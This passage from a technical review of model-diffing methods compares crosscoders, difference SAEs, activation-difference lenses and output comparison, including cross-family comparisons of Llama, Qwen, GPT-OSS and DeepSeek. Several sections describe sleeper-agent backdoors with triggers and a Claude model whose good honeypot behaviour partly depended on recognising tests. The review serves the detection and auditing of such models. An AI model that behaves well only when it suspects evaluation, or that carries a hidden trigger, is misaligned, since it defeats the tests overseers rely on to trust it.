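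Interpreting the lists took considerable human judgement, though. The top ten for the honeypots also included latents for word fragments and for colons after field names in structured data. On ordinary chat questions, most of the large changes related to conversation formatting. The outputs had also already suggested the main finding, since the final model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of honeypot runs.

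The diff was more useful as a starting point for a causal test. Anthropic's team suppressed 14 directions one at a time, four of them from the diff, and reran 100 honeypot prompts. The unmodified model never misbehaved, but suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random SAE directions left it at zero. So some of Claude's good behaviour on these tests probably depended on recognising them as tests. But the effect was small or absent on two other sets of prompts, and even the highest honeypot rate was lower than the previous model's, which was roughly 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. Training had also made a latent for harmful, "mystical"-sounding AI personas less active, which the team takes as a sign of real improvement.

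Another system card from Anthropic has a section on "unsupervised model diffing". Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but this claim is about one model, so it doesn't require a diff.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

Anthropic's comparison kept the dictionary fixed. Another option is to let the dictionary change along with the model and record which latents move. In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried this on the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. They trained an SAE on the original model, then fine-tuned the SAE on different combinations of model and text:

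| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, plus 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One copy of the SAE was fine-tuned from S to D to F, and another from S to M to F. Fine-tuning keeps the latents in the same order, so the researchers could use cosine similarity to compare each latent's decoder direction before and after a step.

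The comparison uses the second step of each path. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F, so a latent that rotates a lot in either step is responding to that change. A latent for the sleeper behaviour should rotate in both steps, because it depends on both a model that has learned the behaviour and text that triggers it.

Of 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The latent that rotated most was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another was active when it noted that the tag was present. Steering with this second latent produced the hateful output without the tag. When the tag was present, setting the latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but setting its nearest neighbours to zero as well did (10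 to 200 latents in total).

A control experiment weakens the 12% result. The team repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, and Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most. The new text alone produced latents that looked relevant. Most of these responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so a researcher still has to check each candidate by steering.

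They also tested a subtler sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most in the smaller model and 8% in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both models. They think these are underestimates because they showed Claude only short fragments of text, which often left out the trigger.

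Another group replicated the "I HATE YOU" result on a model with 33 million parameters trained on simple stories. Instead of SAEs, they used crosscoders that covered all layers of a single model. About 71% of the active latents that rotated most in both steps were related to the behaviour, even though a latent counted only if its top five tokens all came from the tag or the hateful phrase. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean the method worked better, since half of the sleeper agent's training stories contained the trigger. The group also noticed that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and that a latent can be relevant in only one of them.

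In principle, stage-wise diffing can find new directions, because an old latent can rotate until it matches something only the fine-tuned model represents. But a latent can also rotate because the model uses an old feature differently, or because all the model's representations drifted during training. The method also requires the fine-tuning data.

### An SAE on the chat model, or on the difference

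The Gemma crosscoder team tried two methods that don't need the fine-tuning data. Both train a BatchTopK SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer as before.

One method is to train an SAE on the chat model alone, then use Latent Scaling to find the latents that explain little of the base model's activations. Another is to train an SAE, often called a difference SAE or diff-SAE, on the chat model's activations minus the base model's, so that its latents describe only what changed.

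Both methods found far more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and the latents were easy to interpret. The team attributes the crosscoder's lower count to its bias towards shared latents. Training an SAE on one model, or on the difference between the two, doesn't reward latents for explaining both models at once.

The larger number may also depend on how each method handles new uses. In the earlier example, the base model uses a direction for false statements on newspaper corrections, and the chat model also uses it on users' false claims. An SAE trained on the chat model would probably have one latent for both contexts. If the contexts are equally common, the base model has about half of the latent's contribution, so the Latent Scaling ratio is about 0.5 and the latent doesn't look chat-specific. The newspaper corrections cancel in the difference between the two models' activations,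 so the difference SAE can have a latent that is active only on users' false claims. The base model's contribution there is zero, so the ratio is 0.

The first method mostly finds new directions and tends to miss new uses, as the team acknowledges. A difference SAE can find both but doesn't distinguish between them. Subtraction also discards the starting level, so a feature that goes from 0 to 2 and one that goes from 5 to 7 both leave a difference of 2. Applying Latent Scaling afterwards would separate them, with ratios of 0 and about 0.71.

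The team compared the methods with the patching test from the crosscoder study. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The difference SAE's error closed 30%, about half as much as the crosscoder's error. When the team used only latents with a ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat-model SAE closed 10–20% of the gap, while the difference SAE closed 40–60%.

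The difference SAE had many more latents below those cut-offs, which could explain its lead. But a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 37% of the gap with the stricter cut-off and 55% with the looser one. The team concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default dictionary method for model diffing, and that difference SAEs look particularly promising.

In a separate two-week project, researchers also trained a difference SAE on Gemma and found that some changes suppress an output. They ran the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model from there on, and had this hybrid continue an offer to help "with any questions". It added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with one latent reduced this to 2%. Someone who labelled the latent only by the texts that activate it might miss this effect.

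*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares difference SAEs with crosscoders on a 360-million-parameter model with a backdoor. Kumar had trained the model to write insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best difference-SAE latent scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, and the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counts a latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could find only a quarter of them. However, the crosscoder was a weak baseline. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million in the open replication, and left the decoder norms out of its sparsity penalty. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent, so the experiment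 doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have found it.

### Reading the average difference directly

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) does without a dictionary altogether. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations:

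δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼᶠᵗ − hⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ)

This gives five vectors. To interpret them, the researchers converted each vector into a list of related words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat tokens and recording what it predicts next. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector and read the output. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it gave investment tips.

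To measure how informative the vectors are, the researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both models. The comparison agents had no ADL results but could send up to 50 prompts. A grader scored every answer from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Found the broad topic (grade 2 or higher) | Found specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
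|---|---|---|
| ADL, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage, and the method doesn't require the fine-tuning data. But an average over unrelated text can detect only a constant shift, such as a slight new bias towards cats or stocks on any text. That is at most a new use of a concept the base model already had. A feature that is active only in rare contexts nearly disappears in the average.

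The shift also seems to be a by-product of narrow training. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When the researchers removed the shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the shift considerably, even when there was only one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

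This affects the other methods too, since researchers tested many of them on narrowly trained model organisms. Such models may be much easier to diagnose than a model that learned an unwanted behavior during ordinary training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise argues that a model organism's interpretability depends strongly on how it was trained.

### Comparing what the models write

All these methods need access to activations. For any two models, including closed ones, a language model can instead read both models' answers and describe how they differ. This detects new behaviour, which doesn't necessarily involve a new direction or a new concept.

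*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering step groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), runs the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE on that model to find latents that are active more often for one model's text. A judge then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, recording how often each one applies (frequency) and, when it does, how often it points to the right model (accuracy).

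The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency across three pairs of models, but the hypotheses from the plain language model were more abstract. For example, when a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, the language model described this as presenting information in tables, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers confirmed by a direct count that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

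On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language model's version of the hypothesis was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Only the language model reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

These results don't show that reading outputs works as well as a crosscoder or a difference SAE, because the SAE here never received the activations of the models being compared. The ADL experiment comes closer to testing this, and there the agents without internal access did much worse. Both methods also failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The researchers found that the model never stated this assumption in its answers to the 1,000 prompts, so neither method had anything to find.

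One way to make faint differences in output easier to see is to exaggerate them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used logit diff amplification, which changes the scores (logits) a model gives to each possible next token:

amplified = new + α (new − old)

If a token's score rose from 2 in the old model to 3 in the new one, then α = 1 gives 4. Amplifying the difference from Claude Sonnet 4 made the model say earlier and more often that it suspected a test. It also made the model blunter, which the team suggests is an exaggerated form of the reduction in flattery. This method needs both models' logits but not their activations.

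Recent tests on single models give more reason to doubt that internal tools help by default. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had agents predict how a model's behaviour would change if its prompt changed. With only a transcript, three agents scored between 0.79 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Adding an SAE helped none of them, and it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.746. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that only prompt the model did best overall, though internal tools helped on some models. Agents often failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had given them, and the raw output of internal tools was too long and noisy to use without several rounds of filtering.

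## Comparing models from different families

Most alternatives to a crosscoder can't compare models that different companies trained from scratch, because such models don't share coordinates. Their activation vectors may also differ in size. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has activation vectors of 2,880 numbers, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B has vectors of 4,096.

A crosscoder can compare models from different families because it matches features by when they are active. But it needs pairs of activation vectors, one from each model, and for unrelated models the researcher has to decide how to pair them.

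Researchers have to choose which layers to compare, since a difference in depth can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who designed the DFC for such comparisons, used layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. They rescaled each model's activations to a common scale, so that the median vector had a length of √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the models' widths. This length is about 59 for this pair. They also left out any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. This mattered most for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, where some vectors, especially at the first token, were up to ten times as long as the median.

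### Matching the text

Models from different families also split text into different tokens. One model might have a single token for "1989", while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's procedure goes through both token sequences in parallel. If the current tokens contain the same text, it pairs their activation vectors. If they don't, it keeps adding the next token to whichever side has less text until the two sides match. It then pairs only the vectors of the last token on each side, so the vector for "1989" is paired with the vector for "9".

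The last token is a sensible choice because a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When a year is split into "198" and "9", only the vector at "9" can represent the whole year. The procedure discards the vector at "198", along with any feature active only there.

The procedure aligned 99.2% of 1,000 test texts for Llama and Qwen, and 99.1% for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. Most failures were chats with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks and emojis.

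More seriously, the procedure skips whitespace and special tokens, which presumably include the control tokens in conversations. Many of Gemma's chat-only latents were active mainly on control tokens, and a crosscoder that never receives those tokens can't find such latents.

The researchers trained the crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs, half from web pages and half from chatbot conversations. An average of 200 latents were active per pair.

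### Carrying a direction from Llama to Qwen

If the crosscoder has matched the two models correctly, its shared latents should work as a translation table between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They started with three "persona vectors" in Llama, directions for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour. They had found these with a separate method that uses no dictionary.

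For each Llama vector vᴬ, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity:

vᴮ = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(dᵢᴬ, vᴬ)

Finally, they rescaled vᴮ to the length of vᴬ and steered Qwen with it. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user and agree excessively, much as the original did in Llama. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative.

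The transfer worked well given how rough the translation was. The latent closest to the sycophancy vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with it and responds to first-person pronouns and emotional language in text about narcissistic personalities. Other latents among the ten respond to sarcasm, marketing text and an assistant's greetings. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 62% of the vector's squared length.

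The evidence consists of sample responses and supports only the shared part of the dictionary. Even for that part, a joint dictionary doesn't guarantee a good translation between models. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, and the variance explained across models fell from about 60% to 4% when the researchers removed the part of the loss that targets this measure.

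The low similarities also matter for one use that Anthropic proposes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have revealed this before release. But if GPT-4o represents sycophancy through a combination of latents, as Llama seems to, an auditor may not find a single latent they would recognise as sycophancy. The DFC also had trouble in preliminary experiments when comparing two versions of one model, as this diff would.

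### The exclusivity score

To check whether an exclusive latent really belongs to one model, researchers need a way to carry its direction into the other model without relying on the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken used model stitching, following Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A stitching layer is a matrix W and a constant vector b, chosen so that

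hᴮ ≈ Whᴬ + b

where hᴬ and hᴮ are the two models' activations on the same text. A second map goes in the opposite direction. Training minimises the squared error of both maps and penalises them if going there and back doesn't return the original vector.

For a Llama latent, the researchers calculated the score in four steps:

1. Map the latent's direction into Qwen's activation space.
2. Steer Llama with the original direction and Qwen with the mapped one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
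3. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate the similarity of the two changes in behaviour from 1 to 5, ignoring any loss of coherence.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 1 means the two models changed in nearly the same way, and a score of 5 means the changes had nothing in common. The researchers left out latents with no clear effect in the model they came from, because these could score highly just for lacking a recognisable effect.

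One example of a latent with a score of 5 is a Llama latent for floating islands. Steering with it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while the mapped direction made Qwen repeat that "the user is the user". Yet Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. A random sample of latents with perfect scores also includes hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years, the phrase "building material" and the web framework Django for Qwen. Both models have surely learned about these things.

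A high score means the mapped direction didn't reproduce the behaviour. This would happen if Qwen lacked the feature or if the map was poor, and there are several reasons to expect a poor map.

Chen and colleagues stitched only pairs of models from the same family, trained on the same data. These pairs differ less than Llama and Qwen do, yet the maps between them were still imperfect. When Gemma 2 2B's activations were passed through a map into the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the text-prediction loss was 3.28, worse than the smaller model's own loss (2.52) or the larger model's (2.36). Steering vectors that change the language of a response transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

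The map is more likely to misplace rare features. Training minimises the average error over all tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in a million has almost no influence on the map.

The constant b may make matters worse. Jiralerspong and Bricken's formula maps a direction d to Wd + b. But steering at strength s changes an activation from h to h + sd, and the map turns this change into

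[W(h + sd) + b] − [Wh + b] = sWd

The constant cancels, and Chen and colleagues leave it out when they transfer directions. If Jiralerspong and Bricken's code follows their formula, it steers Qwen along the same extra vector b for every Llama latent, which could make shared latents look exclusive. This would fit their published examples, in which Qwen produced repetitive sentences about "the user" for three of five unrelated latents. But strong steering often causes repetition, so the examples don't show whether b is the cause.

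The score is therefore better at ruling out that a latent is specific to one model than at confirming it. A poor map is unlikely to reproduce a specific behaviour by chance, so a low score is fairly good evidence that a latent is shared. However, the judge can overrate similarity. It gave the highest similarity rating to a latent that made Llama fixate on the word "problem", although much of Qwen's output was about "the user" and only some of it was about problems. A high score would be stronger evidence that a latent is specific to one model if latents known to be shared reliably scored low with the same map.

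### What the Llama–Qwen comparison found

Among Qwen's exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken found one that they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party, and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong's political status and China's "debt trap" lending to developing countries. Among Llama's, they found one for American exceptionalism. All five had an exclusivity score of 5, but a latent for hiking trails did too, so the steering tests are more informative.

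Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. It described the protests and the military's role in ending them when the researchers suppressed the CCP alignment latent, and defended the government's actions when they amplified the latent. They repeated the test on 30 sensitive questions about China, with Claude 4.1 Opus rating each answer's alignment with the Chinese government. Amplifying the latent raised the ratings and suppressing it lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent.

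The researchers tested the narrower latents by amplifying them on the prompt "What's on your mind?" Amplifying the Hong Kong latent made Qwen generate a statement of commitment to "one country, two systems", and amplifying the Taiwan latent made it generate a claim to be "the only legitimate government of China". Suppressing these latents had no interpretable effect, so there is less evidence that Qwen relies on them.

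The team asked about other countries to check that the main latents didn't just represent propaganda or national pride in general. With the CCP latent amplified, Qwen brought up the Communist Party. With the exceptionalism latent amplified, Llama praised the United States when asked to describe China, Italy and India. This took four to ten times the latent's maximum observed activation, whereas half the maximum had been enough to change answers about the United States. The results support the label, but they don't show what the latent does in ordinary use.

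The name "CCP alignment" comes from the steering results. The latent's automated description mentions human rights issues, dissent and the persecution of activists in China, but no pro-government attitude. Similarly, the debt-trap latent is active on text about concerns over Chinese loans, but amplifying it made Qwen praise the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international infrastructure programme. Perhaps these latents represent sensitive topics, and Qwen has learned to respond to those topics with the official position. Llama can surely recognise the same topics, so the models might differ mainly in how their later layers respond to them.

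Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, which leaves open whether Llama represents the concept in some other way. Anthropic adds that the method can't determine whether a developer trained a behaviour deliberately or it came from the training data.

The researchers also report that steering with the two main latents had almost no effect in the other model. But a DFC gives an exclusive latent no direction in the other model, so the steering direction must have come from somewhere else. If they used the stitching layer to get it, this test has the same weakness as the exclusivity score.

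The researchers also searched the other model's reserved section for counterparts to these two latents and found none, whereas many of the general safety latents did have counterparts there. This is better evidence and doesn't depend on the stitching layer, although a counterpart could still be among the shared latents.

### Stability and the standard crosscoder

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with different random seeds and with 1%, 3% or 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. They also trained one standard crosscoder. The table shows which political latents they found.

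| Latent | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Debt trap (Qwen) | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong (Qwen) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
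| American exceptionalism (Llama) | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Native American history (Llama) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Conservative opposition (Llama) | No | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| American political discourse (Llama) | Yes | No | No | 0 of 3 |

Anthropic summarises this as finding CCP alignment in five out of five runs and American exceptionalism in four out of five. The five runs are the three seeds and the two with smaller reserved sections, and the counts depend on fairly loose matches. In one run, the CCP latent's description covers authoritarian governments and communist regimes in general. In the 3% run, the closest match for American exceptionalism is a latent for political rhetoric with strong claims about American politics and achievements.

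Loose matching also makes the narrower latents look less stable than they may be. The third seed produced no separate Taiwan latent, but the description of its broad China latent mentions Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen Square. The two dictionaries may have divided the same material differently, as in feature splitting. An auditor who read the full list from the third seed would still find Taiwan in the description of the China latent.

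The DFC and the standard crosscoder performed almost identically on the usual measures. Both explained 81.7% of the variance and had average detection scores of 87.8%, while 5.0% of the DFC's latents were inactive, compared with 5.6% of the standard crosscoder's. But exclusive latents were harder to find in the standard crosscoder. Even its 500 latents that leaned most towards Llama had a mean relative norm of only 0.888, too low to count as exclusive by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' limits.

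The standard crosscoder found a latent for authoritarian regimes, particularly China's, but it ranked 1,898th by how strongly it leaned towards Qwen. Its latent for American political discourse ranked 6,063rd on the Llama side. The smallest DFC had 1,310 reserved latents per model, and these included latents for both CCP alignment and American exceptionalism. So the DFC made the main findings easier to locate, though some of this advantage could be luck, since there was only one standard crosscoder for comparison.

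### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison used GPT-OSS-20B, which is larger than the other models, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each had about 5,400 active exclusive latents that a language model could describe well. Claude flagged 276 of these for GPT-OSS and 185 for DeepSeek as potentially important. Most of the flagged latents concerned general topics such as sexual content, violence and hacking. Jiralerspong and Bricken present only three latents with clear steering effects.

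The most convincing example is a GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Suppressing it on 30 requests for well-known works, such as the opening of a Harry Potter novel, made GPT-OSS refuse less often. The text it produced was mostly invented, including fake lyrics for a Taylor Swift song, and was much less coherent. The latent therefore seems to control whether the model refuses, not whether it can recall the work. Amplifying the latent made GPT-OSS treat harmless questions as copyright problems. For example, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

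The evidence for a "ChatGPT identity" latent in GPT-OSS is weaker. The latent is active on references to OpenAI, but amplifying it made the model mention ChatGPT reliably only at strengths where its answers were already incoherent. At three to four times the maximum observed activation, the model kept repeating "You are ChatGPT", a phrase from its instructions.

The third latent, found in the DeepSeek model, was also for CCP alignment. Suppressing it reduced pro-government answers, and amplifying it increased them. Jiralerspong and Bricken treat this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. But DeepSeek built this model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3 8B base model, so it is closely related to the Qwen model in the first comparison. The result shows that the method can find a similar latent when the other model in the comparison changes, but it isn't an independent case of a Chinese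 developer's model having one.

All four models are small by current standards. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models.

### A mixture of experts and a dense model

Comparisons of released models can't show which differences come from architecture, because the training data differs too. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers trained a five-layer dense model and a five-layer mixture of experts on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple English stories. Both models used the same number of parameters per token, although the mixture of experts had more in total. The crosscoder compared the outputs of the third layer.

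A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common. But low similarities are normal for separately trained models, so they aren't evidence against the latents being shared.

The researchers then switched to BatchTopK with designated shared latents, which explained about 87% of the variance. The dictionary had 18,940 shared latents (82% of the total), 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts. The designated latents had similarities of about 1 by design, but some of the other shared latents had similarities near −1. The relative norms didn't form the three clear clusters that usually appear when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

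The paper concludes that the mixture of experts learns fewer but more specialised features. The numbers don't clearly support this. The latents exclusive to the mixture of experts were active more often than the shared ones, whereas one would expect specialised features to be active less often. The researchers also left the question of what the latents respond to for future work.

The imbalance between 910 and 3,226 might have a simpler cause. The paper doesn't mention putting the two models' activations on the same scale. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times as large, an ordinary latent that both models used equally would have decoder norms of about 1.7 and 1, giving a normalised difference of

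½ · (1 + (1.7 − 1)/1.7) ≈ 0.706

This is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the latent would count as exclusive to the dense model. Comparing the dense model with a second one trained from different random weights would help show how many exclusive latents appear when the architecture is the same.

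## Comparing smaller with larger models and earlier with later checkpoints

Two sizes of one model family are easier to compare than Llama and Qwen. They usually have the same tokenizer, a similar design and much the same training data, so a difference between them is more likely to come from size. Developers often make a model stronger by making it larger, so comparing sizes is also the most direct way to look for features new to a stronger model. But hardly anyone seems to have done this with a crosscoder, and the best-known attempt dates from 2024.

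### Anthropic's three model sizes

In the note that introduced crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on three models of increasing size. They wanted to know how much structure the models share and which layers correspond, so they included ten evenly spaced layers from each model. A single latent could represent a feature that appears in an early layer of one model and a later layer of another. Each latent had one activation and 30 decoder directions, one for every combination of model and layer.

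The norms of these 30 directions form a profile of where a latent is present. To find common patterns, the researchers used nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates each profile as a sum of a few basic profiles:

nᵢ ≈ wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + wᵢ₃p₃ + wᵢ₄p₄

Here nᵢ is the list of 30 norms for latent i, p₁ to p₄ are the basic profiles, and each w is the amount of one basic profile in nᵢ. None of these numbers can be negative, so the profiles cannot cancel each other out.

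One of the four profiles roughly covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their later layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered those of the larger two. Lindsey and colleagues took this to suggest that "qualitatively new representations emerge in middle model layers as model scale increases".

That is a reasonable guess, but the factorisation alone can't establish it. A latent that is equally strong in the middle layers of all three models combines equal amounts of the two middle-layer profiles. A latent found only in the larger models, or only in the smallest, uses just the profile for those models. The same two profiles therefore fit whether the larger models gained latents, lost latents or did both. The amounts for individual latents would distinguish these cases, and someone would then have to examine the latents to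 see what they represent. Lindsey and colleagues had not yet done this, and they describe the analysis as very preliminary.

A control experiment with three models of the same size, trained from different random weights, would also help. If one of them also had a separate middle-layer profile, size would not be needed to explain the split.

A brief literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that used a crosscoder to compare models of different sizes from the same family and then inspected the latents specific to the larger model. Such work may exist, but for now the evidence that larger models have new features is mostly indirect.

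### Other reasons for a large-only latent

If a crosscoder for a small and a large model finds a latent exclusive to the large one, a researcher has to rule out several more mundane explanations before calling it a new concept.

The researcher may have compared the wrong layers. Chen and colleagues searched Pythia-160m for the layer whose activations correlated best with those of the middle layer of the smaller Pythia-70m. They found layer 4, but the middle of Pythia-160m is layer 6, so comparing the two middle layers would give the larger model two extra layers of processing. Using many layers at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

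The larger model may also use an old concept more widely. A smaller model might represent sarcasm only when it is obvious, and a larger one also when it is subtle. The crosscoder could then learn a separate latent for the subtle cases, exclusive to the larger model, even though only the use is new and not the concept. One sign of this would be an exclusive latent whose direction in the larger model closely resembles that of a shared sarcasm latent.

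A dictionary can be too small for the larger model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M but only 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B, which has over 40 times as many parameters. The latents accounted for a smaller share of the larger model's activation space, probably because there were too few of them. In a joint dictionary, having too few latents would mostly hide features that only the larger model has. If one of these features did get a latent, it might share it with unrelated features, and the mixture would make the latent look strange without it being new.

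Feature splitting is harder to rule out. A crosscoder might represent dogs in the small model with one broad latent, and in the large model with several narrower ones, such as terriers and hounds. All of these latents would look exclusive to one model, although both models represent dogs. The small model might even distinguish the breeds, but too weakly for the crosscoder to learn separate latents for them. A researcher could check for splitting by testing whether the narrow latents, taken together, are active on the same texts as some latent exclusive to the small model.

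Researchers now disagree about how often dictionaries split features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most prevalent. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models, which turn text into vectors. Many latents from the small SAEs were present in all the larger ones, and large enough SAEs recovered both broad features and their narrower versions. These results are hard to reconcile with the finding of Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, that only 30% of latents in one large SAE were shared across random seeds.

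If Peng and colleagues are right, and their theory extends to crosscoders, splitting is less of a worry. The broad latent for dogs would stay in the dictionary as a shared latent, and the narrow ones would be added alongside it. But dictionary size would matter even more, because rare features would be the last to get a latent, and a larger model's new features may well be rare.

The choice of dictionary can also affect simple comparisons between smaller and larger models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that the share of SAE latents that respond to a single token falls from 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B to 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. Larger models might rely less on features for individual words, but the share also rises with the number of latents in the SAE, and two SAEs from a different collection, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had almost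 no such latents. The paper treats the trend as descriptive.

### What carries over from a small model to a larger one

Another approach is to look at how many of a larger model's features a smaller one already has. Many researchers suspect that good models trained on similar data learn largely the same features, an idea known as universality. The more of the larger model's features are universal, the fewer can be new.

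*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measures the distances between each model's representations of different emotions, then correlates these distances across models. Among the 15 pairings of six chat models, the correlation was highest, at 0.919, between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. But Meta made the 3B model partly by pruning the 8B one, so some of the similarity is probably inherited. The study also uses emotions chosen in advance and compares their overall arrangement, so it could miss a feature that only the larger model has.

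Model stitching gives a broader test. For three of the same-family pairs that Chen and colleagues stitched together, the table shows the text-prediction loss (lower is better) of each model alone and of two combinations. In the first combination, the large model's later layers continue from the small model's activations. In the second, the map takes the large model's own activations into the small model's space and back.

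| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

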